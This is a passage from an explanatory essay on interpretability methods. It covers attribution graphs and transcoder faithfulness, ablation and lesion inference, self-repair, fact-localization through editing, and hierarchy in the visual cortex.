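If a source has activity 4 and each unit of its activity raises the target's input by 0.5, the arrow has weight 2. If the target's other arrows have weights 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3. The arrows into a feature therefore account for its whole input, and f then determines whether that input makes the feature active.

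This sum works only if influence between features is linear, which it is not in a transformer. Attention is one reason, because the model's activity also determines where each head attends. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the attention patterns on the prompt and hold them fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, use the same method.

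The transcoder's predictions are also imperfect. An error node holds the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one, so the graph's numbers match the model's exactly on that prompt. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody knows what they represent.

A short prompt can still produce millions of arrows. To decide which boxes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up influence along paths of every length. If A is the table of arrow strengths, scaled so that the arrows into each box total 1, the sum is

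B = A + A² + A³ + …

A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ paths of three, and so on. The sum ends because the graph has no loops, so every path is finite. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the boxes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

### How faithful are the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues published several checks on their method:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
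| Does the model still choose the same next token when transcoder features replace its MLPs? | Yes on 50% of test prompts (18-layer model) |
| How large is the average error in predicting MLP outputs? | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Does influence in the graph predict the effect of ablating a feature on later features? | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Does a disturbance have the same effect in the graph's version of the model as in the original? | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, then falling |

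The 50% figure comes from prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it leaves out the easiest predictions. It also describes the replacement model without error nodes. Adding them makes its outputs match the original model's perfectly, but only because they supply whatever the features missed.

The last two rows give more direct evidence about mechanism. That evidence is stronger for short chains of influence than for long ones, because discrepancies build up over layers and can become very large. Both tests also held attention fixed in the original model, so they could not detect any influence that works by changing attention.

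Individual experiments confirm less of a circuit diagram than they seem to. When attention is held fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to change the features it points to directly, because the same weights determine both the arrow in the diagram and the result of the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects further along the chain are the informative ones. They also tried intervening at different layers and usually reported the layer with the largest effect.

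### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. In small models, the reason is known to be an "induction" head, which finds the word that followed the last "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended omitted the same kind of information. It traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct.

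The 2022 circuit diagram shows how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, while a graph with frozen attention patterns would show only that the name movers copied "Mary". The omission therefore comes from freezing attention, not from using boxes and arrows.

Explaining attention in terms of features is possible but laborious, because the explanation has to credit pairs of features. A head's attention from one token to another depends on the product of something at the first position and something at the second. With about a hundred active features at each position, two tokens give some 10,000 pairs for every head. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the computation may also be spread across heads, and it was in the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Their method splits the weights that produce attention patterns, so it can describe how those patterns are computed without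 freezing them.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, but sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to guess which inactive features to add to the graph. In another graph, for a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace the refusal back to its source.

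### A step that disappears

A graph can also contain a wrong connection while every number in it is right. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take a network with two steps:

a = relu(x)

b = relu(a − 1)

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce this with two features that both read x at the first layer. One computes relu(x) and writes a, and the other computes relu(x − 1) and writes b directly. At x = 3, the network and the transcoder both give a = 3 and b = 2. They also agree for every other x, since both give b = 0 when x is below 1 and b = x − 1 otherwise.

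If we keep x at 3 but set a to 0, b becomes relu(0 − 1) = 0 in the network but stays at 2 in the transcoder, which has no connection from a to b. The transcoder's diagram shows x driving a and b in parallel, whereas in the network x drives a and a drives b. Here the tool hides a sequence of steps, the kind of structure that critics accuse such tools of imposing.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this failure in a trained transcoder. In the longer version on the forum LessWrong, the network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1. Its first layer checks whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ. Its second layer has one neuron that fires only if the inputs differ within both pairs.

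The cross-layer transcoder was trained on all 16 possible inputs and reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer, whose features cannot write to later layers, learned a second-layer feature that used the first layer's results.

The training penalty helps to explain this, because it depends on the length of a single vector that joins everything a feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a vector of length √4 = 2, while four features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have vectors with a total length of 4. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds relatively little to the penalty.

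The evidence from real models is less direct. On GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed almost all of the model's top prediction to features in the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread the contribution fairly evenly over all layers.

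The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included a feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which was also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing this feature changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no matching feature and suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The suppression result supports the per-layer explanation, but the LessWrong version acknowledges that the model may in fact rely on memory and that the extra step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

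In the discussion below it, one commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy network with values other than +1 and −1. That test might expose the lookup table, but it would not expose the relu example, because the two versions agree on every input and differ only when someone intervenes on a. The difference doesn't affect output predictions, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to control b by editing a. Another commenter tried one of the proposed remedies, a separate penalty for each layer, on the Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

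Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard of truth either. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a transcoder trained on a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. In 5% of the training examples, the list had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this whole list, although the network treats it like any other. This reduced the transcoder's total activity, because one feature could replace three.

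Olah largely removed it by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. He presents the result as preliminary and expects an exact match to be undesirable in real models.

A case from Ameisen and colleagues' own work comes closer to a loop. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. Merging them makes the graph much easier to read, and some of the repetition probably just keeps a signal strong as the residual stream grows.

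But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. Mutual influence in a feedforward network would look like this, since it would unfold across layers instead of over time. The cross-layer graph cannot show this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model works this way, their method misrepresents it.

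### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid an unfaithful stand-in by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They measured each neuron's activity inside the MLP, before the MLP mixes its neurons into an output. Circuits built from these neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the individual numbers in the MLP output. About 200 neurons accounted almost entirely for how the model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects.

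Arora and colleagues also repeated a case that Anthropic had studied with cross-layer transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Because the two studies used different models and units, their agreement makes it less likely that the intermediate step "Texas" is an artefact of transcoders.

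Neurons need no error nodes, and they can't skip a step the way a transcoder can. In the relu example, *a* would have its own box, with an arrow to *b*. But neuron circuits are hard to read, and Arora and colleagues still freeze attention when they calculate the arrows.

### Impossible, expensive or easy to draw

A graph without cycles can't show a path from a box back to itself. This leaves nothing out of one forward pass of an ordinary transformer, which has no such paths. A looped model needs a separate set of boxes for each round, and a model that writes many tokens needs a new graph for each token. Freezing attention is a more serious restriction, because models use some components to redirect others.

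A circuit diagram can show redundant or widely shared work, but finding that work takes many tests. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them. Finding an order of influence that changes with the input is also laborious, because each attribution graph covers one prompt and a researcher would have to compare many graphs. To show mutual influence, a diagram needs a box for each part at every layer where it acts, and cross-layer transcoders are designed to remove that repetition.

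Circuit diagrams represent distributed work well when the parts run in parallel and attention is not the part that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, and the model needs both to reach 95. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change, but not always what the new digit would be.

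## Does removing a part show where a function is carried out?

When Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads took over, so the drop in performance did not match the job the removed heads had been doing. Such experiments follow a line of reasoning that neurologists have long applied to lesions, or areas of brain damage. If a patient loses the ability to speak after damage to one region, neurologists infer that the region carries out speech. Interpretability researchers make the same inference when they ablate a head, see a score fall and assign the function to that head.

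If removing a part stops a behaviour, the experiment shows only that the behaviour depended on that part. Cutting a lamp's cable puts out the light, but the cable doesn't produce light. To assign the function to the part, a researcher also has to assume that the rest of the system keeps working as before.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists knew that one deficit is weak evidence that a function has its own part. A patient who can read concrete words such as *table* but not abstract ones such as *idea* may have lost a part that handles abstract words, or may have a single damaged reading system that fails on the harder words first.

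A double dissociation, in which another patient shows the opposite pattern, rules out the explanation that one kind of word is just harder to read. One such patient, known as CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse on concrete ones. If a single system read both kinds and abstract words were just harder, damage to it could not harm concrete words more than abstract ones. Many researchers therefore treated a double dissociation as near-proof of separate modules.

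Doubts about localizing functions by lesion go back at least to the psychologist Karl Lashley. In the 1920s he trained rats on mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places and tested them again. Their performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed, and much less on where. Lashley took this as evidence that memory is spread across the cortex. But a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, so a lesion almost anywhere might deprive it of one of these senses.

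In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994), Martha Farah argued against the underlying assumption that damage to one part leaves the others working normally, which she called the locality assumption. For example, some patients lose knowledge of living things but keep knowledge of objects, which suggests a separate store for each. Farah described a network that instead divided knowledge into how things look and what they do. Most of what it knew about living things was visual, so damaging the visual units impaired its knowledge of living things most. The damage even impaired its knowledge of what living things do, because the undamaged units had relied on support from the visual ones.

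David Plaut's 1995 simulation, which *Commentary on Thomas* summarises, produced a full double dissociation between concrete and abstract words without a separate module for either. His network converted written words into meanings through feedforward connections, and recurrent connections among the units then cleaned up the result. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on the recurrent connections to read them and less on the feedforward ones. Damage to the feedforward connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

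Plaut's network did contain two sets of connections with different jobs, so the double dissociation pointed to a real division. The usual interpretation would have mislabeled that division, because one set produced a meaning and the other cleaned it up. A more serious problem is that random damage to either set could produce either deficit, so a single unusual patient would be a poor guide even to which connections were damaged.

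Chance can produce apparent double dissociations even in a network without separate modules. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found them in a network with a single route and mechanism, and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve. If random damage affects two tasks equally on average, about 23 of 1,000 damaged networks would still lie more than two standard deviations from the average in favour of one task, and about 23 in favour of the other. A researcher who reported only these extreme cases would seem to have found two modules.

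Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers should weigh each case alongside other evidence. Separate modules would produce double dissociations, so finding one is still some evidence for them, but weaker than researchers once thought.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Errors in lesion studies of brains and trained networks are hard to check because the design of these systems is unknown. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by simulating a chip that engineers already understood. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several old video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some of the remaining transistors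 were necessary for only one game.

If removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* from running, the usual inference is that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition and none is specific to a game. The measurement was correct, and neither noise nor recovery from the damage confounded it. The error came from describing the transistor by the behaviours the experimenters had chosen to test.

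*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of description, which helps locate the error. A cash register can be described by what it computes (a sum), by its procedure (add the last digits, then carry) or by its physical parts. A lesion study identifies the parts a behaviour needs, but not the procedure that connects them.

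*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut scores by about 41% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 60% on arithmetic. General scores fell by only 1%. Zeroing five random heads cut the GSM8K score by about 6% and barely affected arithmetic. The first five heads therefore matter far more for mathematics than most do, which shows that some abilities are not spread evenly over the model. But the experiment doesn't show whether those heads carry out arithmetic or, for example, move digits to other components that do.

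### When either part is enough

Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which a removal makes an important part look useless. Take a system with two parts:

output = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

Suppose a model has two parts, a and b, that both equal 1, and its output is 1 if either part is 1 and 0 otherwise. Setting only one part to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither contributes.

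The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the credit by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. If a comes first, it adds 1 and b adds 0. If b comes first, it adds 1 and a adds 0. Each part therefore gets 0.5, which is fairer than zero but hides how the parts combine. Replace max with min, so that the output needs both parts, and the Shapley values stay the same:

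| | max(a, b): either is enough | min(a, b): both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing b alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint loss minus the two single losses | 1 | −1 |

The last row distinguishes the two systems. A positive value means either part can perform the function without the other, and a negative value means neither can.

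Attention heads in real models can show a weaker form of redundancy, in which no single head is decisive. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models that take both images and text respond when an image conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the answer from training. Ablating all of them flipped some of the model's predictions, but in 85.5% of those cases no single ablation was enough. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B, that figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

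Single ablations still reduced the lead of the answer learned in training by 0.2 to 1.7 points. An experimenter who recorded only whether the answer changed would have missed most of these contributions. How distributed a function appears therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, later components change their output after a removal, whereas in the max example b does nothing new when a disappears. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. The researchers first measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score, or logit, of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured how far the score fell.

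McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause, even though removal also deprives later layers of an input. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. Over 1,209 factual prompts, such changes made up for about 70% of the lost score at middle layers.

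Dropout cannot explain the backups, because this model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

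Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. If removing the head reduces the stream's size by about 2%, rescaling adds back roughly 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

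They also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no backup component has become active.

### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like that subtraction. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a component switches on when a signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal all along. They therefore varied the signal gradually.

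They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion weights true statements and matching false ones. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of values, or doses, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal activity, at λ = 0 they were halfway between the values for the true and false versions, and at λ = −1 they had the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

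contribution = own part + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the core neurons even when nothing is missing, while one with a positive γ passes their signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses, and these lines also predicted the results at doses in between, but they held only within the normal range of activity. The team had chosen components whose output was linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere in the model.

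*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit as "dormant". Removing the three main name movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the increase had helped preserve the lead.

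The eight heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal, so as a group they were not completely dormant. Their contribution also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which fits a graded response better than a switch. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all as counterweights. The two papers disagree mainly about whether to call such heads backups, and less about the measurements.

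In many models, layers offset one another even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions in which neighbouring layers change the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's change. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The pattern was absent early in training, and changing the strength of one layer's output led the next layer to adjust its correction. Removing a layer therefore also changes what the next layer corrects. GPT-2, the best-studied model for self-repair, did not show this pattern, so it may differ from many later models in this respect.

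### Does self-repair change with size?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. They used indirect-object sentences and removed enough heads to take away 0.5 points of direct support for the right name. The 410-million-weight model made up the whole loss and slightly more. In the 12-billion-weight model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 points remained lost.

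Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the right name. These heads subtracted about 1.1 points in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to lift.

The large model still responded to the damage. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from adjusting, the harm rose by about 0.30 points, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. One selected head accounted for 90% of the helpful response in the model with 1 billion weights, compared with 34 heads in the model with 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

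On this task, removing a single part is less misleading about the total loss in larger models than in smaller ones, but the heads that respond to the removal are harder to find. The result covers only one sentence pattern, and models with many more than 12 billion weights may behave differently.

### Silencing, damage and recovery

Biologists also have to consider time. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues in which temporarily silencing a region involved in song disrupted zebra finches' singing at once. Permanent damage to the same region also disrupted singing, but the birds recovered. The recovery would be hard to explain if the region carried out an essential step. Otchy and colleagues concluded that sudden silencing had also upset the circuits downstream.

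Ablating part of a language model resembles the sudden silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the model cannot relearn. Later components then receive combinations of activity that may never occur on any real input. Rushing and Nanda give this as a reason to distrust ablations, and they suspect that some self-repair is only a side effect of this unnatural activity. An ablation can therefore exaggerate a part's importance by disturbing other parts, or understate it when other parts compensate.

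A 2016 study by Li and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also describe, examined how quickly brain activity recovered after brief silencing. Mice had to prepare a movement, then wait through a delay before making it. During the delay, the activity of neurons at the front of the motor cortex in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

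Permanent removals could have shown that either side is enough, as in the max example, but not that an intact side restores the other, because a removed side can't recover. The brief silencing revealed that influence. Since the influence can run in either direction, neither side has a fixed rank above the other. The same experiment can't be done within a single forward pass of an ordinary transformer, because each layer acts only once.

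### What better designs cost

Testing parts together can find redundancy that removing one part at a time misses. The table shows how many runs each design would need per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, not counting one run of the intact model.

| Heads removed | What the design can find | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | Heads that nothing else replaces | 144 |
| Every pair | Two heads that cover for each other | 10,296 |
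| Every set of three | Three heads that cover for one another | 487,344 |
| Each other head, with and without a chosen set of three | Heads that matter more once that set is gone | 283 |
| Every possible set | Exact Shapley values | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Gong and colleagues propose the design with 283 runs. They rank heads by how much more damage removing each one does after removing the chosen set than in the intact model. They prove that this comparison can be necessary, because measurements in the intact model cannot distinguish a backup that is completely inactive there from a head that does nothing.

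When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, their ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score of their ranking fell to 0.40, so it wasn't just picking out heads that matter after any disturbance.

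The saving depends on already knowing which set to remove. The method also worked less well beyond the documented backups. Across 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Researchers can also re-test every remaining head after each removal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a study that did this with a model of 48 heads. Removing each head on its own had caused substantial losses in 17 cases. The researchers then repeatedly removed the least important head and re-tested the rest, because a head that seemed unnecessary at first might become essential once others were gone. Removing all 48 this way takes 1,176 tests, and a different order of removal might leave a different set of heads.

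Resampling, which patches in activity from other text instead of zeros, reduces the problem of unnatural activity without removing it, and doesn't address redundancy. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zeroing the output reduced the size of the final stream on every token where the head mattered most, while resampling did so on 91% of those tokens. Resampling is also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each case, and each replacement requires another run.

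### Does editing work where a fact is stored?

A researcher can also change a part instead of removing it, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The best-known example uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts in language models. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more information about the fact they attribute to that place.

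On average, the largest effects appeared in early to middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to edit weights there and made models give new, false answers. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts were stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the tracing and editing results matched for individual facts. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, testing each edit at several layers. If editing works by changing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this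 to 94.8%.

These percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

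Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a forward pass, while editing finds where a change can override the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the criticism to truthfulness. Following earlier work, they used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed vector to each chosen head's output to make the model's answers more truthful. The edit worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

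But the earlier method computed the added vectors from the same activity that the probes had used, so it may have favoured the heads where probes did well. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as edits at the chosen heads, and about as good as training the whole model to be truthful. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five worked equally well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If several unrelated heads can each control truthfulness, then controlling it by editing one head does not show that it is located there.

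*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends localization. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that turn it into the required form of answer. An edit to the second kind can succeed on the original question but fail when the question takes another form, because the model can still retrieve the fact another way. Edits to the lookup components were more robust to changes of format and to attempts to retrain the model on the lost facts.

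This is stronger evidence than a changed answer, since an edit that only overrides the output should be easier to get around. The experiment would still need Wang and Veitch's comparison to show that the location itself matters. That means making the best available edit at randomly chosen components, then applying the same format changes and retraining.

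## Is the brain organised as a hierarchy?

The idea that a network processes information level by level owes much to research on vision. In 1959 and 1962, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, where most signals from the eyes enter the cortex. Some neurons, the "simple cells", fired when an edge at a certain angle appeared in a certain place. "Complex cells" fired for an edge at their preferred angle anywhere in a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines the output of several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

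Later researchers extended this scheme upwards, with neurons for edges feeding neurons for contours, which feed neurons for whole objects. In monkeys, the areas involved form the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Kunihiko Fukushima built the scheme into an artificial network in 1980, and the image-recognition networks of the 2010s have a similar design.

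### What the 1991 diagram sorts

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published a diagram of the monkey's visual cortex that still shapes how neuroscientists picture it. They sorted the areas into levels by the cortical layers in which their connections begin and end, though many viewers assume that an area's level is its number of steps from the eye.

The cortex is a sheet of tissue with six layers of cells. Every area contains these layers, whereas the layers of an artificial network follow one another. A connection that begins mostly in the upper layers of one area and ends in layer 4 of another counts as forward. One that begins mostly in the deep layers and ends outside layer 4 counts as backward. The diagram arranges the areas so that, in as many cases as possible, forward connections point up and backward ones point down.

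Computer searches later showed that this rule does not determine a single arrangement. Hilgetag and Goulas recount that hundreds of thousands of arrangements fit the data equally well, each with six violations among more than 300 connections. They differ in the number of levels and the order of the areas, and only V1 and V2 keep the same level in all of them.

Suppose area A sends forward connections to areas B and C, which aren't connected to each other. B can then go above, below or beside C without breaking the rule. Each pair like this leaves a choice open, and 18 independent choices between two options give 262,144 arrangements.

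Six violations are still remarkably few. If forward connections form a circle, as the inhibitory links do in McCulloch's net, every arrangement breaks the rule at least once. Connections with random directions would form many such circles, so far more than 2% of them would break the rule even in the best arrangement. The cortex is therefore ordered, in the sense that a single arrangement can fit the direction of nearly all its connections. But the data don't determine which arrangement is correct. V1 is at the bottom of all the best-fitting arrangements, while the level of V4 varies among them.

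It is less clear what the order means for vision. Hilgetag and Goulas trace it to gradual changes in the structure of the cortex. V1 has densely packed neurons and sharply distinct layers, and both features weaken towards the higher areas. Connections from areas where these features are stronger to areas where they are weaker tend to have the forward pattern, so the levels may be a by-product of this gradient. Hilgetag and Goulas also ordered the areas without using the cell layers, choosing the line that kept connected areas closest together. By that measure, the visual cortex was more sequential than a randomised network of the same size, but less so than a strict chain. In a 2007 paper with Jay Hegdé, Felleman himself concluded that visual processing "neither is hierarchical nor parallels the anatomical hierarchy".

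### Matching brain areas to network layers

In the 2010s, comparisons with artificial networks seemed to supply the evidence about function that the diagram lacked. Researchers showed the same photographs to a person or monkey and to an image-recognition network, then measured how well activity in each brain area and each network layer predicted the other. Early areas such as V1 best matched early layers, and late areas such as IT best matched late ones. Since the network's layers run in a strict order, many researchers took the match as support for a hierarchy in the brain.

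Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, turned the match into a number. They used brain scans of three people looking at photographs, and tried to predict the activity of each network unit from each of five visual regions, numbered from 1 for V1 to 5 for a group of higher areas. Each unit received the number of the region that predicted it best. The score is then

score = rank correlation(layer number, region number)

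over all the units that the scans could predict. Nonaka and colleagues averaged this with a second version that predicts the scans from the network. A score of 1 would mean that later layers always match higher regions, and a score of 0 would mean no such trend. When they predicted one person's brain activity from another's, the score was 0.59, which they treat as an upper limit. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, scored 0.42. A 152-layer network called ResNet-152-v2 scored 0.14.

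Across 29 networks, the more accurate ones tended to score lower (r = −0.73). A network can therefore recognise objects well without following the brain's order. This weakens the argument that the order must exist because any good solution to the task would need it.

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) raised the more basic objection that the activity of a brain area and of a network layer can vary together even if the two have different functions. Sexton and Love argued that if the two correspond, the rest of the network should still identify the object when activity from the brain area replaces the layer's activity. Their test resembles activation patching, except that the replacement activity comes from a brain.

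They used VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. Brain recordings and network units have different scales and numbers of dimensions, so Sexton and Love first learned a linear translation, W, from one to the other. They fitted W on some of the images and tested it on the rest:

answer = later layers(W × brain activity)

Sexton and Love used two sets of human brain scans and recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys. On the test images, the network received only the translated brain activity. For the human scans, the researchers measured how well the network picked the right category. The monkeys had seen images that didn't fit the network's categories, so for those recordings the researchers compared the network's answers with the ones it gave for the images themselves.

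Every brain area, including V1, worked best at the later layers. When Sexton and Love analysed the monkey recordings by correlation, they found the familiar pattern of early areas matching early layers, so the difference came from the test, not unusual data. They concluded that every stage of the ventral stream contains high-level information about object category, even though most activity in the early areas reflects simple image features.

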